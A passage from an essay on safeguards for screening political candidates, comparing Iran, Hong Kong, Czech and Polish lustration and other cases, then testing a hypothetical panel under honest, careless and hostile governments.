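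Iran's constitution requires a president to have, among other things, "trustworthiness and piety" and a sincere belief in the principles of the Islamic Republic. The Guardian Council approved seven of nearly 600 applicants in 2021, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL, and six of 80 in 2024, according to The Iran Primer (2024). Many applicants had no real chance, so the approval rates matter less than who was approved. The Council had previously rejected two of the six men it approved in 2024, one of them twice, according to The Iran Primer's *Candidates*. The winner, Masoud Pezeshkian, was one of the two, rejected three years earlier. His piety is unlikely to have changed enough in that time to explain the different decision.

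In 2021 the Guardian Council also barred Ali Larijani, a conservative former speaker of parliament, from running for president. He asked for the reasons before the vote, and the Council's spokesman replied that the law did not oblige it to give them in public, according to a news report archived by CIMPLE. Khamenei said on television that some candidates "were wronged", but the Council kept its list, and Ebrahim Raisi won easily on a turnout of 48.8 per cent. Iran International's *Former Iran Speaker Barred From Presidential Race Challenges Decision* (2021) describes the seven reasons that emerged in December, which included relatives in Britain and America, a luxurious lifestyle, and partial responsibility for the state of the country. Larijani told the Council, "Just say that you wanted to get rid of me," and asked whether the approved candidates' relatives never travelled abroad.

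In 2021 the Chinese government rewrote Hong Kong's electoral rules so that only "patriots" could govern the city. The city's chief executive now appoints a committee to review every candidate, with advice from the national security police. Nobody can challenge the committee's decisions in court if they rest on the opinion of the city's national security committee. Before the December 2021 legislative election, the reviewers approved 153 of 154 candidates and rejected one because he held a public post that made him ineligible. By then many opposition politicians were in jail or abroad, and others saw no point in applying. Turnout fell to 30 per cent, from 58 per cent in 2016.

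### How Prague and Warsaw screened former communists

Czechoslovakia's 1991 screening law, which the Czech Republic kept, was based on what people had done. For five years it barred former secret police officers, their listed informers and senior Communist Party officials from many appointed posts. The interior ministry looked each person up in the old files and issued a certificate. The files were unreliable, since officers had listed some people only as possible recruits, and in 1992 the federal Constitutional Court removed this group from the law. Many people who remained on the lists sued and won. The law did not cover seats in parliament, so voters could still elect a former informer.

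Poland chose a milder method in 1997. Candidates and senior officials had to declare whether they had knowingly worked with the communist security services. Those who admitted it could still run or stay in office, and voters learned of the admission before they voted. People were banned only if a court found that they had lied, and the ban lasted ten years. In August 2000 judges cleared both the president, Aleksander Kwaśniewski, and his predecessor, Lech Wałęsa, two months before they ran against each other. The procedure still had serious faults. In *Matyjek v. Poland* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights found that a member of parliament had been denied a fair trial, partly because he could not take his notes on the secret files out of the registry.

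| Case | What assessors judged | Who chose them | Where people could appeal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer, 1954 | Character and associations | A hostile chairman | The commission he chaired | Annulled after 68 years |
| Zaid, 2025 | The "national interest" | Nobody, as the president decided | Courts, on the method only | Access restored after ten months |
| Iran | Piety, trustworthiness and belief | Mainly the supreme leader and his chief justice | The Guardian Council itself | Serious rivals often excluded |
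| Hong Kong | Loyalty | The chief executive | No court in national security cases | Almost no opposition candidates |
| Czech screening | Past posts and secret police files | The interior ministry | Courts | Exclusion from appointed posts, with many corrections |
| Polish screening, 1997 | A false declaration | The head of the Supreme Court named the investigator, and judges decided | Higher courts | The president and his predecessor cleared before an election |

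Poland and the Czech Republic also had free newspapers and changes of government, which may explain much of their better record. Even so, Poland's law was harder to use for persecution than Iran's would have been in the same country.

### Rules about acts that apply to everyone

If a rule bars candidates only for provable acts, they can try to disprove the accusation. Its main weakness is that it misses patient malevolent people with clean records, whom supporters of testing most want to find. A government can also choose the disqualifying acts to exclude particular people. Before Iran's 2021 election, the Guardian Council set limits on age, rank and criminal record, which sound more objective than piety. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Spells Out Election Terms, Potentially Bars Candidates* points out that these might rule out a 39-year-old minister, a Revolutionary Guards officer below the rank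 of major general, and the reformist Mostafa Tajzadeh, who was jailed during the 2009 protests. A fair rule would therefore have to ignore convictions for protest or speech, and legislators would have to set it well before anyone knew who was running.

Incumbents should face the same examination as challengers. Larijani's question about other candidates' relatives was effective because the Council evidently hadn't held those candidates to the same standard. The American clearance system has a more basic gap, since the president can revoke everyone else's clearance but never has to qualify for one. This exemption is deliberate, because otherwise security officials could veto the voters' choice. Examining a sitting prime minister also has drawbacks, since it takes up time in office and lets investigators see sensitive papers. The easiest way to evade equal treatment is to assign twenty investigators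 to one candidate and two to another, which nobody will notice unless the assessors publish how much work they did on each.

### Choosing the assessors

If rival parties each choose half the assessors and a finding needs more than half the votes, neither side can condemn an opponent alone. The US Federal Election Commission works much like this. It has six members, at most three from any party, and needs four votes to act. The drawback is frequent deadlock, which lets offenders on both sides escape. A party can also stop such a body from working by leaving seats empty, and for most of 2020 the commission had too few members to act.

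Drawing assessors by lot makes them harder to bribe or select for their loyalty. Ancient Athens filled most of its offices by lot and examined every new official before a council or jury, whose members it also chose by lot. The examiners asked whether the official treated his parents well, paid his taxes and had done his military service, and any citizen could accuse him. These questions were mostly about conduct, but the examinations still became political. After a brutal oligarchy fell in 403 BC, accusers used them against its alleged supporters, despite an amnesty.

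Choosing panel members by lot also gives no protection if one side controls the pool. Suppose the government and the opposition each nominate 30 people, seven of the 60 are drawn, and an adverse finding needs five votes. The government's nominees will hold at least five seats in about 21 per cent of draws. If ten of the opposition's nominees are replaced by those of a party that calls itself independent but is loyal to the government, the government's side will hold at least five seats in 57 per cent of draws. Drawing a fixed number from each side's list stops the balance from depending on chance, but then somebody must decide which parties count as the opposition.

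The US constitution allows Congress to create a body of this kind. Under the 25th Amendment, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can declare the president unable to do the job, and the vice president then takes over. Congress may replace the cabinet in this procedure with "such other body" as it creates by law, but it has never created one. A 2020 bill by Congressman Jamie Raskin would have filled the body with doctors and former senior officials, chosen in equal numbers by the two parties' leaders.

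The vice president would still have to agree. If the president objected but the vice president and the body insisted, Congress would have to decide within about three weeks, and keeping the president out of power would take a two-thirds vote in both houses. These requirements make a partisan removal very hard, but they also protect a malevolent president whose party stays loyal. Because the procedure is meant for presidents who are unable to do the job, removing one who is cruel but capable falls outside its purpose.

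### Publishing findings instead of barring people

An institution that can only inform voters is less useful to a persecutor, because the target stays on the ballot. Poland's 1997 law came close to this model, since it set no legal penalty for an honest admission. But voters may not care about what they learn. Hungary's prime minister Péter Medgyessy stayed in office after a newspaper revealed in 2002 that he had been a communist counter-intelligence officer. People who think voters should decide will accept this risk, but it means that disclosure might not have stopped Hitler. A hostile government can also press banks, employers or party leaders to treat a published finding as a ban.

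Assessors should publish their reasons along with the result. When Iran's Council finally explained itself, outsiders could see how weak its case was, but by then Raisi had been president for months. Publishing reasons can invade a candidate's privacy. The Council had told Larijani that publication would not be in his interest, and that could be true of someone whose file describes a family illness. The candidate could decide whether to release such details, as long as the panel always published the act it had found and the evidence for it. A panel could still evade this rule by giving vague reasons, as in Kendall's case, or, less obviously, by relying on secret evidence. A simple remedy would be to bar findings that rest mainly on evidence the candidate's lawyer cannot see.

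### Deadlines, figures and penalties

An appeal needs judges whom the assessors did not choose, and it has to end before the assessors' decision does its damage. Poland's judges met both conditions in the cases of Wałęsa and Kwaśniewski. A judge eventually agreed with Zaid too, but by then he had lost access to classified papers for ten months and turned clients away. However, a court that must rule in two weeks will sometimes wrongly clear a dangerous candidate. Officials can also undermine the deadline by withholding the file until the thirteenth day, so a finding should lapse unless the government hands over the evidence at the start.

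An expiry date makes supporters defend a measure again under new circumstances. One of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers lapsed this way in 2020. But a useful measure may also lapse during an unrelated dispute. Legislatures usually get around an expiry date by extending the measure. The Czech parliament extended its five-year screening law in 1995 and made it permanent in 2000, both times over President Václav Havel's veto. Requiring a two-thirds vote would make it harder for one party to renew a measure alone.

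Figures on how often assessors flag candidates from each party are easy to publish and can reveal a bias that no single report shows. But raw approval rates may mislead. Hong Kong's approval of 153 out of 154 candidates looks more tolerant than Iran's approval of six out of 80, although both systems shut out opponents. Statisticians would also have to count people who withdrew, were in prison or failed to get the required nominations. If the numbers are small, chance alone can produce a gap between parties, and publishing details could identify a candidate whom the panel had cleared.

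Penalties for misuse are the weakest of these protections. New York City paid Adrian Schoolcraft $600,000 after police officers had him taken to a psychiatric ward, so taxpayers bore the cost. Criminal charges would frighten individual officials more, but they could also make honest assessors afraid to find against anyone powerful. A persecutor's own prosecutors will not charge his helpers, and the helpers may expect a pardon if someone else charges them. Penalties work better if they can still be imposed after the government leaves office, for instance if the time limit for prosecution starts only then.

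### What existing law requires

In *Winterwerp v. the Netherlands* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights set conditions for confining someone as mentally ill outside an emergency. Objective medical evidence must show a genuine disorder, the disorder must be serious enough to require confinement, and the confinement may last only as long as the disorder persists. The court added that a state cannot detain people simply because their views or behaviour differ from a society's prevailing norms. The United Nations' 1991 principles on mental illness, which are not binding, forbid basing a diagnosis on political status or treating nonconformity with political values as a determining factor.

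In a more recent judgment, *Spivak v Ukraine* (2025), the court required safeguards to work in practice as well as in law, as Widlas-Klimsiak (2026) explains in *Providing Psychiatric Care Does Not Justify Imposing It*. Ukrainian doctors had medicated a man named Spivak against his will for almost two years. He could not start a review of his confinement, the first three hearings took place without him, and the hospital treated his objections as symptoms. The ruling came more than ten years after he had left the hospital. Since the Council of Europe expelled Russia in 2022, people have been unable to take new Russian abuses to the court.

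The Council of Europe's 1996 resolution on former communist officials is the closest precedent for a test of malevolence. Under it, a state must prove each person's guilt, allow a defence and an appeal to a court, and not use screening for revenge. The accompanying guidelines advised limiting bans from office to five years. They also advised against screening candidates for elected office unless they asked for it, because voters are entitled to elect whomever they wish.

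In 1999, the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, set a similar standard for banning political parties. It considers a ban justified only if a party uses or advocates violence to overthrow the democratic order. Peaceful calls for a different constitution do not justify a ban, and a court must decide after a fair and open hearing. Under this standard, a government could not ban a party for hostility or fanaticism alone.

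No international standard yet covers personality tests for politicians. The hypothetical republic's original Fitness Board, which bars candidates who score 30 on a psychopathy checklist, would clearly breach the spirit of the 1996 guidelines because it punishes candidates for their disposition and overrides the voters. A panel that only publishes proven misconduct would fit the guidelines much better.

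### One assessment under three governments

Suppose the republic abolishes the Fitness Board and creates a panel to examine candidates for prime minister. Irena Vos, the dockworkers' lawyer, is running for the opposition. The new law combines most of these safeguards:

1. The panel may consider only provable acts from the past fifteen years, such as violence, fraud, threats against staff and unlawful orders.
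2. Government and opposition parties each nominate 30 retired judges and investigators. A public draw picks four from each list, and an adverse finding needs six of the eight votes.
3. The panel examines every candidate, including the prime minister, four months before the election.
4. It publishes its findings and reasons beside the candidate's reply, and everyone stays on the ballot.
5. Judges drawn by lot decide any appeal within 14 days, or the finding lapses.
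6. An independent auditor publishes figures for each party. The law expires after eight years, and fabricating evidence or leaking a draft is a crime.

Under an honest government, a former clerk claims that Vos threatened him during the strike. The panel interviews him and two witnesses, concludes that Vos shouted but made no threat, and clears her. It also publishes its finding that a candidate from the governing coalition forged invoices. But it has no evidence against the finance minister, a cruel and careful man who gives his worst orders in private, so the rule about acts has failed to stop him. The panel can at least avoid helping him by announcing only that it found no listed act, so that he can't campaign on an official finding of good character.

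A government that means no harm carelessly gives the panel too few staff. An investigator finds an old assault conviction for "I. Vos" and doesn't check the date of birth. Even a balanced panel can be unanimously wrong, and all eight assessors sign the finding. A draft leaks, and for a week the newspapers call Vos violent. A local reporter then uses a case number in the published reasons to discover that the convicted woman is a retired baker named Ilse. The judges annul the finding nine days after Vos appeals, but nobody ever looks for the person who leaked the draft.

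The hostile government starts earlier, by paying for a small party that votes against it on minor matters and so counts as part of the opposition. This party nominates 15 of the 30 names on the opposition's list. Four names are drawn from that list, and the government needs at least two of them to be the small party's nominees to condemn Vos. It has about a 70 per cent chance of getting them. Meanwhile, a friendly local judge convicts her of "coercion" for organising the strike. The panel publishes the conviction but reports nothing against the prime minister, because the police have given it no information.

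| Safeguard | Honest government | Careless government | Hostile government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provable acts only | Clears Vos but misses the finance minister | Fails through mistaken identity | Fails once a court convicts her of "coercion" |
| Balanced panel | Holds | Fails, as all eight sign | Probably fails, through the sham party |
| Same examination for incumbents | Holds | Weakened by lack of staff | Fails, because police withhold evidence |
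| Publication, with no bar | Holds | Limits the damage | Holds, so Vos stays on the ballot |
| Published reasons | Hold | Expose the error | Hold, since voters can see that "coercion" meant a strike |
| Fast appeal | Not needed | Holds | Holds only while higher judges are independent |
| Figures for each party | Hold | Hold, but few people read them | Expose a one-sided pattern |
| Expiry date | Forces a fresh debate | Parliament may renew without one | Holds if the government lacks two thirds |
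| Penalties | Deter leaks | Fail, as nobody investigates | Fail until the government loses power |

Three of the first four safeguards fail, or probably fail, under the hostile government. The fourth keeps Vos in the race, and she can use the figures and reasons in her campaign. The old Fitness Board would have removed her from the ballot based on one captured assessment. But the safeguard that protects Vos would not have kept out the finance minister, and voters could have elected him even if he had left a trail of evidence.

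### When the government repeals the safeguards

The hostile government would then amend the law so that a finding bars the candidate. Sceptics object to every such design on the grounds that a government able to persecute people can also repeal whatever protects them. In Hong Kong, for example, the Chinese government announced its overhaul of the elections in March 2021, and the city's legislature had passed the details by the end of May, after nearly all the opposition members had resigned or lost their seats.

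The reply is correct about governments that face no independent court, press or election. Iranians can see what the Guardian Council does. According to The Iran Primer, Larijani's brother Sadegh, a member of the Council, called the 2021 disqualifications "indefensible", but the list still stood. People also tend to recognize the value of safeguards late. Rouhani complained in 2024 that the Council would not give the people its reasons, but AGSI says he had not opposed such manipulation while it benefited him.

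Most authoritarian-leaning governments are weaker than Iran's, at least for a few years, so delay can matter a great deal. The republic's constitution could provide that any change to the assessment takes effect only after the next election, as the US constitution does for changes to the pay of members of Congress. The government would then have to beat Vos once under the old law before it could use the new one, or openly break the constitution in the middle of a campaign. Either would be riskier than telephoning a friendly assessor. An open breach would also force judges, civil servants and the government's own members of parliament to decide publicly whether to go along with it.

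By 2023, Poland's governing party, Law and Justice, largely controlled the Constitutional Tribunal. That May, five months before an election, the party passed a law creating a commission on Russian influence, whose members parliament would appoint. The commission could ban people for up to ten years from posts that control public money. Poles called the law "Lex Tusk" after its most obvious target, the opposition leader Donald Tusk.

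President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the party, signed the law, but the United States and the European Union objected, and four days later he proposed removing the bans. That weekend hundreds of thousands of people marched through Warsaw in support of the opposition. Parliament accepted Duda's changes over the summer, so the commission could still publish an accusation but could no longer ban anyone. It did not start work until September. The opposition won a majority in October, though voters had many other reasons to want a change. On 29 November the commission recommended that Tusk should not hold a post responsible for national security. The new parliament dismissed the commission's members the same day, and Tusk became prime minister two weeks later.
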